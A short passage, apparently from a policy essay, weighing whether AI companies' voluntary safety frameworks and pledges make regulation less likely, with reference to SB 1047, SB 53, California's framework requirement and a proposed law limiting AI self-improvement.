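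The calculation for Halden depends heavily on the assumption that the promise makes the law less likely to pass, and there is little sign that the frameworks had this effect. Supporters of SB 1047 cited companies' promises as a reason to pass it. Anthropic backed SB 53 partly to stop companies from abandoning their existing practices. If a promise doesn't make a law less likely, the public loses much less when the company withdraws the promise, although false reassurance can still do harm.

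Some promises also became law before companies could drop them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so Anthropic could not simply drop that practice as it dropped its pause pledge. The objection is strongest for promises that no legislature has adopted, which include the most expensive ones. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation to govern the pace of frontier development and limit how far AI systems could improve themselves. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following it voluntarily.
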